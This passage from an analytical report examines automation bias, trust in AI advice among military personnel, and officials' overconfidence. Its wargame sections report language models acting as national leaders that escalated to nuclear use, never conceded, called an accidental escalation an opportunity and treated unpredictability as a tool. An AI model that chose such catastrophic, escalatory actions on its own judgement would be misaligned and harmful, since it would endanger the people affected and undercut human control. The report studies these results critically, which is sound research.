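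*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports similar evidence from medical software. People in the experiment missed errors that the software had not flagged and acted on incorrect alerts, but correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing errors. The article concludes that the remedies tested so far, including those that encourage people to verify the software's output, have had little success.

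Explanations can make over-reliance worse, but Liu and Gao cite research in which explanations reduced it when checking the answer was much easier than doing the task alone. In the harbour example, an analyst can quickly check a box drawn around each lorry, but checking a paragraph on why the lorries suggest a landing would mean repeating most of the work. Explanations therefore help least with judgements about intent.

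Warnings about errors require fewer resources. *Check the box!* tested a warning in a personnel-selection task with about 90 people. Those who had read that the system made mistakes spent an average of 74 seconds on one set of detailed pages, compared with 48 seconds in the control group. But they spent about two minutes less on the pages one level above. People who had been made responsible for the decision spent 55 seconds on the details, close to the control group. The times varied widely from person to person, and time spent on a page doesn't show that anyone caught an error.

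The most encouraging result comes from Shaw and Nave's third experiment. One group received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. These people rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% in the control group, though they still accepted it more often than not. They also followed right advice slightly more often than the control group, so they had become more selective instead of distrusting everything. Because they received money and feedback together, it is unclear which made the difference.

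Most of these remedies take time. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle cut accuracy from 52% to 39% when the chatbot was available. When people under this limit consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer and found the right one only about 6% of the time.

### How far the results apply to military staffs

The direction of these effects probably carries over to a headquarters better than their size does. Most participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments lacked specialist knowledge, so relying on the model was often sensible. A naval analyst may know enough to notice that a claimed port call is impossible.

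Studies of other professions suggest that expertise gives only partial protection against bad machine advice. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a simulated engine fire in which an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the wrong engine. Of the pilots who used it, 75% shut down that engine, compared with 25% of those who used a traditional checklist. Radiologists at every level of experience became less accurate when a system gave them wrong recommendations. In another study, experienced pilots were more likely to make errors of omission than inexperienced ones.

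The problem also affects experts who use chatbots. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without a chatbot. With the chatbot, their confidence rose even when they changed a right answer to a wrong one, and the increase was unjustified in about a third of cases.

The stakes are also much higher in a headquarters than in an experiment that pays a few cents per answer. Small payments made people somewhat more careful, but we can't infer from a 20-cent payment how officers would behave in a war. Because the consequences are so serious, an officer might check a warning more thoroughly or might be afraid to reject it.

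An officer who may have to explain a decision to a superior or an inquiry faces much stronger accountability than a participant told to feel responsible during a short experiment. That accountability may encourage the officer to check the machine's advice, but it may also encourage the officer to follow it, if following it seems likely to bring less blame than overruling it.

The recent chatbot experiments tested people individually, but military staffs work in teams. A second officer could catch an error, especially if they read the original reports before seeing the machine's conclusion.

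Repeated use is harder to study. The median participant finished Batista and Griffiths' experiment in 5.4 minutes, which is too little time to learn how a system behaves. Over months, officers might check a reliable system less and less, or they might develop algorithm aversion. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research in which people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even though it performed better than people. An experiment in which almost all the advice is wrong, like Marcoccia and colleagues', can detect excessive trust but not this opposite error. A staff making that error would lose the kind of benefit that correct alerts brought in the prescribing experiment.

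Wrong advice was also far more common in these experiments than it might be in a warning centre, where a system could label hundreds of exercises correctly before it mislabels an attack. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites evidence that automation bias is particularly strong in ambiguous cases, under time pressure and when the medical condition is rare. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that the effect is reportedly strongest when a machine calls a case normal. If the same is true of military warning, officers may readily accept a false "routine exercise" label, as the language models did.

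## Experiments with soldiers, officers and security officials

The cockpit and chatbot experiments mostly used students and members of the public, and the tasks had little to do with defence. A few researchers have since tested machine advice with military personnel and military tasks, usually identifying or striking targets. Research on how security officials handle uncertainty is closer to the work of a warning staff, but it has not tested machine advice.

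### Friend or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave a simple military task to 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by features such as the shape of the wing tips and tail. They practised on five pictures with no time limit and found out after each one whether they were right. They then had 7 or 10 seconds to identify the aircraft in each of ten more pictures, in which part of it was obscured. In the harder rounds, one of the features was missing.

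After giving a first answer, participants received advice from a "human analyst" or an "AI algorithm" in all but about a ninth of the rounds. The instructions described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing. Participants could then keep or change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice, and did so more often when the adviser was well tested. The human analyst's advice led to more changes than the algorithm's when the adviser was well tested, but to fewer when the adviser was still in testing.

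Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI, based on a short quiz and how much the person had heard about AI and used it. They then estimated how often people at each level changed their answer after getting advice from the algorithm.

| Measure of AI background | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (quiz) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
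| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

They compare this curve to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. On this account, people who know nothing about AI distrust it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot can tell when to check it. If that is right, a short introductory course could lead some officers to trust a system more, until further training made them more careful.

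But changing an answer can be a good use of the algorithm rather than automation bias, as when a person misread the picture and then took correct advice. The advice was right only about half the time on a question with two possible answers, so on average it was no more accurate than a coin toss. Participants didn't know that, and a 16% rate of changing answers does not clearly show better judgement than a 25% rate.

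Another result supports the theory better. Horowitz and Kahn looked at people who had done badly in practice, and at the changes they made to their answers that either corrected a mistake or created one. Corrections made up about half of these changes among people with little AI background and nearly 70% among those with the most. People who knew more about AI therefore seem to have been better at judging when to take advice. However, three-quarters of all participants scored below about 0.31 on the index of AI background, which runs to 1, so the results for the highest levels come from a small minority.

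People who got every practice picture wrong changed their answer after the algorithm's advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for people who got them all right.

### The same test at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains many of the US Army's future officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey who had been to university. For the main comparison, they used only the easier rounds with advice from the algorithm, because participants could check that advice against the picture.

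| | Cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to the algorithm's wrong answer | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting the algorithm's right answer | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Regression estimate for following wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The percentages in the second and third rows are shares of all the rounds counted, including those in which the algorithm was right. Cadets could not follow wrong advice in those rounds, so 3.9% understates how often wrong advice misled them. The regression uses only the 870 rounds, from both groups together, in which the algorithm was wrong and the data were complete. This roughly halves the denominator and so roughly doubles the rates. The regression also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and background and trust in AI. By either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as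 the matched public.

The rejection figures are harder to interpret. If the algorithm was right in about half of the cadets' 516 rounds, it gave them correct advice about 258 times. Rejecting it 229 times would mean rejecting it almost nine times in ten, which is hard to believe. Kahn and colleagues probably define following advice as changing one's answer to match it. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, saw that the algorithm agreed and kept the answer would then count as rejecting the advice.

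According to the paper, the 516 rounds were those in which the algorithm contradicted the cadet's first answer. But 236 cadets would have completed only about 524 easier rounds with the algorithm's advice in total, so the 516 must include many in which the algorithm agreed with the first answer.

If so, the similar figures of 44.4% and 45.1% could hide a real difference. During practice, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the matched public 52%. If each group's first answers in the easier rounds were as accurate as in practice, cadets would have disagreed with correct advice about 59 times and rejected it in about 30 of those cases, or half. The public would have rejected it in about 304 of 382 cases, or 80%. This reconstruction is rough, and the cadets' rejection rate depends heavily on the assumed accuracy. It would be about 25% if their first answers were 85% accurate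 and about 60% if they were 70% accurate.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets were as prone to algorithm aversion as the public and that aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups. Neither conclusion is reliable if their count of aversion includes people who agreed with the algorithm. They acknowledge that someone may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the system. The finding on wrong advice is sounder, because a person who changes a right answer to the algorithm's wrong one has clearly been misled.

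### Did training make the difference?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training, including its teaching on AI, makes cadets more likely to use AI systems appropriately, though they say they can't prove it. There is some evidence for this. The academy's theme for 2024–25 was "The Human and the Machine", and cadets scored 0.41 on the index of AI background, compared with 0.25 for the matched public. About 14% of cadets answered both quiz questions correctly, compared with 25 of about 9,000 people (0.3%) in the original survey.

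Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, while the matched members of the public barely responded to the difference. The researchers set the accuracy of the advice separately from this description, so paying attention to testing couldn't help the cadets find the right answer, although it makes sense in general to trust a tested system more.

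The comparison can't isolate the effect of training, because cadets aren't randomly assigned to West Point. The academy selects them, and they know they may use such systems in combat. Only 236 of the 529 cadets the course director contacted completed the survey, in return for a small course bonus. The comparison group came from nine countries and was 43% male, compared with 72% of the cadets.

The public also took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little, because identifying an aircraft doesn't require knowledge of AI and most people still know little about it. But they also attribute part of the cadets' stronger AI background to tools released since 2022. The Dunning-Kruger curve implies that three more years of ordinary exposure to AI could change how people respond to advice. Surveying the public again at the same time as the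 cadets would have removed this problem.

Cadets were also much better at the task. The matched members of the public scored 52% in practice, barely above guessing, and people who can't tell the aircraft apart have good reason to accept help. A cadet who can see the wing tips clearly can reject a wrong answer without any training in AI. A gap between the groups remains after the regression adjusts for practice scores, which suggests that skill is not the whole explanation, although five practice pictures are a crude measure of skill.

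The same regression also counts against the idea that lessons about AI protected the cadets. After controlling for group, participants' AI background did not predict whether they followed wrong advice. If West Point did make a difference, it may have been through general habits, such as care with a military task or confidence in one's own observation.

The experiment measured only errors of commission. When participants received no advice, their first answer stood, so the researchers couldn't observe errors of omission. An academy could test training properly by randomly assigning half of one year's intake to a course, then giving both halves a mix of right advice, wrong advice and missing alerts.

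### What soldiers trust AI to do

A larger study of serving personnel suggests that they trust AI too little rather than too much. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reproduces the abstract of "Black Box Warfare", which describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers built a detailed replica of an AI system that the military uses for targeting and studied how its recommendations affected decisions. They found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Explanations reduced the aversion and, according to the abstract, led participants to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully.

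These participants were closer to the real users of such systems than West Point cadets are, and their caution goes against the common fear that soldiers will approve whatever the software suggests. But they knew researchers were observing them, which may have made them more careful than they would be late in a long shift. Reluctance to follow a recommendation is also a mistake only if the recommendation is good. An explanation that makes soldiers accept more recommendations is an improvement if it helps them tell good ones from bad, but earlier experiments with the public found that explanations can also make false claims more convincing.

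Officers who are cautious about AI strike recommendations may be less cautious about AI warning assessments. They can see that approving a bad strike recommendation may kill civilians, whereas accepting a label such as "blockade rehearsal" harms nobody directly.

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed a more senior group, officers attending the US Army and Naval War Colleges, in October 2023. In this conjoint experiment, each officer read nine scenarios in which the US Army used a new AI technology against an equally powerful enemy. The scenarios randomly varied nine features to estimate how much each one mattered, including the technology's purpose, precision and autonomy, the number of civilians killed and the number of soldiers saved. Officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to run from 0 to 1.

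Civilian deaths had the largest effect on officers' trust. Trust averaged 0.47 in scenarios with the most civilian deaths, about 0.31 lower than in those with two deaths at most. Trust averaged 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. Officers preferred systems that shared control with a person (0.68) to fully autonomous ones (0.59), and were particularly wary of fully autonomous strikes. International regulation raised trust by about 0.09 compared with no regulation. Whether China, Russia or an ally had adopted the same technology made no clear difference.

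These officers were selective in their trust of AI, trusting it more for collecting intelligence than for strikes, with an average of 0.68. A false pattern would enter a warning assessment through intelligence, and an officer who worries about an autonomous drone might worry less about software that counts lorries. One officer wanted strike systems without human accountability to be more than 95% accurate. That standard would be less reassuring for strategic warning, where most alarms can be false even if the system detects 95% of real preparations.

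The experiment covers strategic decisions only indirectly, though Lushenko presents the results as evidence about them. The scenarios begin after a war has started, and participants answer questions about a technology that an army is using in it. They don't have to judge whether an exercise is a cover for invasion or whether a government should respond to one. Lushenko argues that the same attitudes probably apply at every level of war, because senior officers have to connect battlefield operations with strategy. But he also cites research in which service members distinguished between AI on the battlefield and AI in the war room, which weakens that argument. For readers who doubt that the results apply to strategic decisions, he suggests further experiments on decisions about deterrence or ending a war.

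The survey also measured what officers said they would trust, and an officer who rated AI cautiously might still accept its assessment during a busy night. Officers gave their ratings after reading the number of casualties and the system's contribution to the mission, whereas a planner has to decide whether to rely on a system before the results are known.

### How sure officials are of their own judgement

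Human review protects against machine errors only if reviewers have a realistic sense of what they know. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) tested whether military officers and civilian officials have this sense. The 1,894 participants came from more than 40 NATO allies and partners and were attending advanced courses at four institutions, including the US National War College and the NATO Defense College. Each participant read 30 to 40 statements, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and estimated the chance that each was true.

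When officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 57% of the time. All 19 groups in the study were overconfident, and 96% of participants would have scored better if they had made every judgement with less certainty. The officials did about as badly as 775 members of the public who took one of the surveys.

Overconfidence can lead commanders to misapply the earlier rule about when to act. If a mistaken deployment would do four times as much harm as failing to deploy against a real threat, a commander should deploy only when the threat is more than 80% likely. A commander who felt 90% sure would deploy, but when officials felt that sure of a statement, it was true little more than half the time.

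Officials also made larger errors about statements they thought were likely to be true. Statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time, a gap of 22 percentage points, while the gap for statements they gave a 90% chance was 33 points. Friedman concludes from this and from a separate experiment within the study that officials are especially prone to false positives, meaning that they tend to believe false statements. He recommends that analysts always consider several hypotheses. If this tendency carries over to machine output, officials who see only "blockade rehearsal" on a screen may accept it too easily.

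These results reflect quick intuition rather than an intelligence agency's finished work. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian government analysts, which found that they were underconfident, and a smaller American study with mixed results. Careful procedures may correct much of the overconfidence, or even overcorrect it. But Friedman argues that first impressions anchor later judgements, that group discussion doesn't necessarily remove individual biases, and that officials under time pressure often have little but intuition to rely on.

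Overconfidence could lead officials to reject correct machine advice or accept wrong advice. An official who is too sure that an exercise is harmless may reject a correct warning. If the machine wrongly supports that belief, the official is unlikely to reconsider it. Friedman's surveys don't show which error would be more common, because they included no machine advice.

Friedman's surveys provide better evidence on training than the West Point comparison. In an experiment within the study, two minutes of training significantly reduced officials' overconfidence. That training concerned their own estimates, so it may not help them recognise a wrong assessment from software. But a college could easily adapt the method by showing officers 40 machine assessments with known answers, asking how likely each one was to be right, and then showing them their results, as Friedman's partner institutions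 did with the surveys.

### Percentages from people and from machines

Many intelligence officials avoid giving probabilities as numbers. In a 2015 memorandum, the US Defense Intelligence Agency said it did not condone using percentages to express likelihood. A 2007 US intelligence estimate explained that precise numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend". If this worry is justified, an AI system that attaches a figure such as "80%" to every assessment could be especially misleading.

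Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested whether numbers create an illusion of rigour among 407 national security professionals and 3,017 members of the public. If so, they reasoned, decision-makers who see numbers should be more willing to support a proposed action, give the analyst's judgement more weight or feel less need to gather further information.

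Instead, decision-makers who read numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information. One possible reason is that vague language makes it easy to overlook the chance of failure. In 2009, for example, General Stanley McChrystal recommended sending 40,000 more troops to Afghanistan because this offered "the best prospect for success". The phrase leaves out how likely success was, and even the best available plan can be likely to fail.

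The evidence is mixed on whether officials' own estimates get worse when they express them as numbers. Friedman and colleagues found that giving numbers made participants more overconfident, especially those whose judgements were least accurate. In Friedman's later surveys, however, officials were about equally overconfident whether they answered in percentages or in words such as "likely".

None of this research tested scores from a machine. The effect on decision-makers might carry over, since "80% likely to be a blockade rehearsal" implies a 20% chance of something else, while "blockade rehearsal" alone does not. In that case, removing percentages from the screen could make officials less careful. But readers may treat a machine's 80% as a measurement, where they would treat an analyst's as an opinion. This would create the illusion of rigour that Friedman and colleagues did not find.

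A machine's ambiguous score adds to the problem, because an official may read it as the chance of a blockade rehearsal when it is only a count of matching activities. An analyst can at least explain a figure when asked.

Officers who use these systems also switch between reading estimates and making them. A commander who sees an 80% score is reading an estimate, while an intelligence officer who combines that score with other reports and writes "about 90%" in the briefing is making a new one. The experiments give some reason to expect the commander to be cautious and the intelligence officer to be overconfident. If the briefing omits the original score, the commander will respond cautiously to a number that is already too high.

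## Wargames and simulated crises

Wargames add an opponent who can react to decisions, which the surveys and picture tests lacked. Players act as leaders or staffs in an invented crisis and make a series of choices.

In some of these games, language models play the leaders. In others, models and people play the same game separately so that researchers can compare their choices. A game could also give a human team an AI adviser. Only that design would show directly whether people trust the adviser too much, since an officer might not follow the advice of a model that orders attacks in a simulation.

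### Models as national leaders

In an early experiment, described in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of the same language model each run an imaginary country. On each of 14 simulated days, every copy could send messages and take up to three other actions. The 27 possible actions, including messages, ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three situations (no prior conflict, a recent invasion and a recent cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times.

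Each action earned points for escalation, from −2 for a peaceful step to 60 for a nuclear one. Average scores were higher at the end than at the start for every model in every situation, although most increases were not statistically significant. With no prior conflict, GPT-3.5's score rose from 10 to 26. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 used nuclear weapons in about 0.2% of their actions, while GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never did. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training on human preferences chose nuclear actions about 7% of the time, once giving the reason "We have it! Let's use it."

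A model could score high without acting violently. In runs with no prior conflict, GPT-4 averaged 9.8 points without a single violent act, while Llama-2 averaged 4.4 and used nuclear weapons. The score adds up a model's actions, and GPT-4 took roughly three times as many as Llama-2. Rivera and colleagues call their results an illustrative proof of concept, and all five models are now out of date.

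In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London had newer models lead two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair met six times and each model played a copy of itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. Twelve games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the other nine could run for 40.

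On each turn, a model first assessed the situation and its opponent, then predicted the opponent's next move. Finally it announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match. Both sides chose at the same time. They had 30 options, adapted from the "escalation ladder" of the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn:

- eight concessions, up to complete surrender
- a return to the starting position
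- eleven diplomatic, economic and conventional military steps
- ten nuclear steps, from a vague warning to an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres

Payne gave each option a value, from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but the models saw only the descriptions. When a model chose a nuclear step, the computer had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with a more severe one. Only the side whose choice was replaced knew about the accident.

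No model chose a concession. The mildest option they used was returning to the starting position, which made up about 7% of choices. In 95% of games, at least one side reached "limited nuclear use", worth 450 points, or a higher step. Payne counts all of these games as nuclear use, but two of the higher steps only threaten cities, so the share of games with an actual strike may be smaller.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
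|---|---|---|---|
| Games at 450 points or above | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Games at 850 or above (threats to cities, or all-out war) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Games in which the model's action was all-out nuclear war | None | One, by choice | Two, both by accident |
| Predictions within 50 points of the opponent's action | 66% | 51% | 59% |
| Average prediction | 6 points too high | 55 points too high | 43 points too low |

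The predictions are less accurate than they look. A model that predicted a diplomatic protest (3 points) when the opponent sent troops across the border (50 points) would still be within 50 points.

Nuclear steps rarely made an opponent back down. Payne gives two figures for how often the opponent de-escalated after a step of 450 points or more, 14% and 18%.

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached 450 points in 17% of its games and lost all four games against other models. When it had a deadline, it reached 450 points in every game and won six out of eight. Payne concludes that a model can look safely restrained in one setting and become dangerous in another.

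The game's rules could explain some of this more simply. The side that takes the more escalatory action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a big enough lead wins the game. A side that concedes therefore usually loses territory, and the models could see the results of earlier turns. Payne suggests that training may make models unable to give in, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. But a sensible player might also refuse to concede under these rules. No people played this game, so there is no way to tell how much of the escalation came from the models rather than the rules.

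### What the models wrote about their opponents

The models' private notes are closer to the work of a warning staff, because in them the models interpret another side's intentions. These interpretations were fluent and often reasonable, but some were wrong at the worst moment. In one game, Claude was well ahead with one turn left before the deadline. GPT-5.2 had earlier made a nuclear threat without carrying it out, and Claude wrote that this "suggests their resolve may be cracking". GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won.

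GPT-5.2 also misread Claude. Once Claude's actions reached nuclear levels, they usually went further than it had announced. GPT-5.2 attributed this to "poor self-calibration", meaning that Claude could not predict or control its own escalation. Payne argues that Claude exceeded its announcements deliberately and that GPT-5.2 was projecting its own preference for consistency onto its opponent. Jervis described this sort of mistake in human leaders.

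Another of Payne's examples is less convincing. Gemini predicted only a nuclear threat from GPT-5.2, although its analysis included the possibility that GPT-5.2's repeated warnings might hide a real strike. GPT-5.2 chose a final warning, which the accident rule turned into all-out war. Payne treats this as a catastrophic failure of prediction, but Gemini's prediction was closer to the move GPT-5.2 chose than the outcome suggests.

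One scenario resembles a false warning. In its briefing, intelligence agencies have "high confidence" that the opponent is in the final stages of preparing a nuclear strike, and the side that hesitates faces annihilation. Payne prints a single briefing for both sides, so apparently each side read this about the other before either had acted.

Gemini, playing against GPT-5.2, launched an all-out attack on the fourth turn. In its notes, it repeated the briefing's phrase about a closing "window for preemptive action", but also mentioned that GPT-5.2 had issued final warnings three turns in a row. Claude, playing against Gemini, began by returning its forces to the starting position. It noted that another part of its instructions rated the intelligence as only moderate, with significant gaps. Later it wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for a first strike.

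Gemini seems to have played the same side as Claude, with the same caveat in its instructions. But the comparison covers one game each, against different opponents, so it can't establish that Claude handles doubtful intelligence better. It does show that a model can use a caveat if the briefing includes it. In the harbour example, the report's compressed wording would have removed the caveat.

The accidents were another source of error. In one game, GPT-5.2 escalated by accident, then wrote that its opponent might now think it was willing to escalate unpredictably, which it called an opportunity. A real government might prefer to explain the accident, but its opponent would have to decide whether to believe the explanation.

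### Models and experts in the same crisis

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared models with human experts, though the models were older and the crisis was different. In their wargame, 214 national security experts in 48 teams advised the US president as Chinese militia boats crowded a US carrier group near the Taiwan Strait. Each team first set the rules for opening fire, including whether to use a new AI defence system that could select targets and fire on its own. The teams then had to choose a response after learning that the system had fired on the boats and caused many Chinese casualties.

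GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game separately. In each game, a model wrote a discussion among six imaginary officials and then chose from the same 21 actions as the experts. The researchers varied three parts of the story.

| What varied | Versions | Effect on experts | Effect on models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the AI defence system | 70–85% or 95–99% | None detected | None detected |
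| Crew's training with the system | Basic or thorough | None detected | GPT-3.5 only |
| China's reaction to the casualties | Calls for calm, or tries to control the air and sea around Taiwan | Changed their choices | Changed their choices |

The first row is relevant to trust in machines. A system that misjudges up to 30% of threats is much more dangerous than one that misjudges at most 5%, but the researchers detected no difference in how experts proposed to use them. With only 48 teams, they could have missed a moderate effect. The result is also about a weapon, and experts might pay more attention to the accuracy of a system that gives advice.

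For 16 of the 21 actions, the researchers found no significant difference in how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose them. That number fell to 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more capable models were less like the experts in this game.

Payne summarises the study as finding that models were "significantly more aggressive" than people, but Lamparth and colleagues write only that models *can* be more aggressive. In the first part of the game, all three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI system pick targets if a person decided when to fire. In the second part, all three were more likely to increase arms production, but there was no clear overall pattern of escalation.

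The measure of aggression is also broad. In the second part of the game, it counts everything except diplomacy and economic incentives as aggressive, even gathering foreign intelligence, which may be the most careful response for a staff that doubts a warning.

The models' simulated discussions differed more clearly from real ones. The simulated officials made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the instructions emphasised disagreement. Describing every official as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the choices. Lamparth and colleagues expected better models to improve the discussions. If newer models still have this fault, a headquarters that asks one to simulate a panel of sceptical analysts may get a single opinion that looks like a consensus.

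### Human teams with an AI adviser

Nobody in any of these games received advice from a model. In Lamparth and colleagues' game, the AI was a weapon, and the organisers told every team that it had malfunctioned, so nobody had to notice a mistake.

In *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea*, Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the Hoover Institution's wargaming programme and worked on both the Rivera and Lamparth studies, describes a game that comes somewhat closer. Players faced a nuclear crisis with no good way out, then received a new cyber weapon that could attack the enemy's nuclear command system. Players were told that the extent and duration of its effects were unclear, but Schneider writes that they "wished away the uncertainty". Those who knew little about nuclear strategy did this most, and they also tended to attack the enemy's nuclear weapons more often.

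This suggests that a clearly stated caveat may not be enough when a technology seems to offer a way out. An AI assessment that a quick strike would work could have the same appeal, while planners might read an unwelcome assessment more sceptically. However, Schneider's article is an opinion piece without figures, and the players overestimated a weapon rather than an analysis.

Schneider also drew on her experience as a US Air Force intelligence officer when she told Joshua Keating that poor officers had always failed to question their sources, but that "with AI, it's so much easier to be confident in the assessment" (Keating, 2026, *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*). Her comment gives a plausible reason to expect over-trust, but it is not a wargame result.

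None of these games tested whether human players would notice a planted false machine assessment. Researchers could give every team the same reports on a military exercise, along with an assessment that was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The errors would include harmless exercises labelled as attacks and real attacks labelled as routine. Researchers would tell half the teams that the assessment came from an AI system and the other half that it came from a human analyst. They could then record who checked the original reports and who took steps that the other side would see.

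Such a game would need many players. Team members influence one another, so each team counts as only one result. Suppose half of all teams would catch a false assessment from an analyst, but only a quarter would catch the same one from a machine. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 58 teams in each group. With teams as large as those Lamparth and colleagues used, that would take more than 500 experts.

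Until somebody runs a game like this, the best evidence on over-trust comes from experiments on individuals, such as the aircraft test at West Point.

### From games to real crises

The wording of a scenario can push models towards a particular result. Payne wrote in his false-warning briefing that success "requires decisive nuclear action", and in another briefing that "all options must be considered" when a country faces annihilation. Models that then use nuclear weapons may simply be following the story. His instructions also describe one leader as unpredictable and dramatic, and Gemini used similar words when it called its unpredictability a tool.

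Payne replies that models need a recognisable setting to draw on what they know about strategy. He adds that each model played both sides and kept its distinctive style, and that the three models behaved very differently when given the same instructions. This is good evidence that the wording didn't determine everything, but the wording could still have made all three models more aggressive. Payne could test this by running the same games with neutral briefings.

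Lamparth and colleagues tested one change of wording by comparing games with and without the president's priorities, which were, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. Including them made GPT-3.5 choose to fire on Chinese vessels about 17 percentage points more often. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did not fire more often, but they became less likely to order their forces to hold fire unless fired upon. An instruction to avoid escalation is therefore not a reliable safeguard when it is listed after other goals.

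Rivera and colleagues accept that their prompts probably affected the results, but point out that real users will also give models goals and historical background. That is a fair reply, so the wording of prompts is a practical problem for military staffs.

The stakes in a wargame are fictional too. Rivera and colleagues told their models that actions would have real consequences and didn't mention a simulation, but it's unclear how that affected the answers. Human players also know that no one will die. Real nuclear crises are too rare to study in large numbers, which is the usual defence of wargames, but their rarity doesn't show that behaviour in a game matches behaviour in a crisis.

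Payne suggests that models may use nuclear weapons so readily because they lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. He also considers that human restraint may be weaker than it looks, because perhaps no crisis since 1945 has tested it hard enough. Having experts play his game would help separate these explanations from the effect of the game's rules.

For questions about warning, the limited list of actions may matter most. A leader who receives a doubtful report of an imminent attack can ask where it came from, order another satellite pass or call the other government. Payne's models could announce their intentions and choose reconnaissance flights, but only as part of a step that also included border incursions. They had no separate option to check the report, so the game can't show whether a model, or a person, would have used one.

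The models also change faster than researchers can study them. Payne expected the models he tested to be superseded soon, and all three companies have since released newer ones. Rivera and colleagues found GPT-3.5 among the most escalatory models and GPT-4 among the least, so one generation can behave very differently from the next. But Payne sees strong similarities between his results and those of an earlier tournament of simpler games with older models, in which Gemini was ruthless, OpenAI's models were cooperative and Claude was flexible. Some differences between companies' models may therefore persist across releases.

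Finally, Payne's study has few independent runs, because its 329 turns come from only 21 games and the turns within a game depend on one another. If deadlines made no difference, all six of GPT-5.2's wins against other models would have about a 3% chance of falling in the games with deadlines. That would be fairly strong evidence if Payne had set out to test only this pattern, but he looked at many, which raises the multiple comparisons problem again. The deadline games also had different and often more threatening stories, and he acknowledges that he can't fully separate the two effects.

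Payne agrees that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions. But one example from them is enough to show that a model can write a plausible, confident account of an opponent's intentions that proves badly wrong one turn later. The games can't show how often this would happen in a headquarters, or whether anyone there would believe the account.

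## Computer warnings and misread signals, 1979 to 2023

Officers have sometimes had only minutes to decide whether a machine's warning was true. The best-known cases involved radars, satellites and ordinary computers rather than modern AI, but in all of them people had to weigh a machine's output against what they already believed about an opponent.

### Attacks that existed only on screens

Early on 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which watches for missile attacks on the United States and Canada, showed a massive Soviet nuclear strike. The National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University that publishes declassified documents, puts the number of missiles shown at 1,400. The screens were showing a drill as a real attack (UPI, 2019) because data for a simulated strike had entered the live warning system.

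*A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) explains why this alarm was more convincing than earlier ones. The warning showed missiles heading for command centres, bombers and missile silos, as in a real first strike. It also appeared at other command posts, which seemed to rule out a local fault. But NORAD's system sent its warnings to those posts automatically, so their agreement was not independent confirmation.

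Officers discovered the error when they contacted the satellite and radar sites and learned that none had detected a launch. By then fighters had taken off, and so had the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war.

A faulty computer chip caused the next year's false alarms. On 3 June 1980, according to The Black Vault, a website that collects declassified documents, screens showed 2 incoming missiles, then 0, then 200. The sensors had again detected nothing. Operators had reason to doubt the changing numbers, because real missiles don't disappear and come back.

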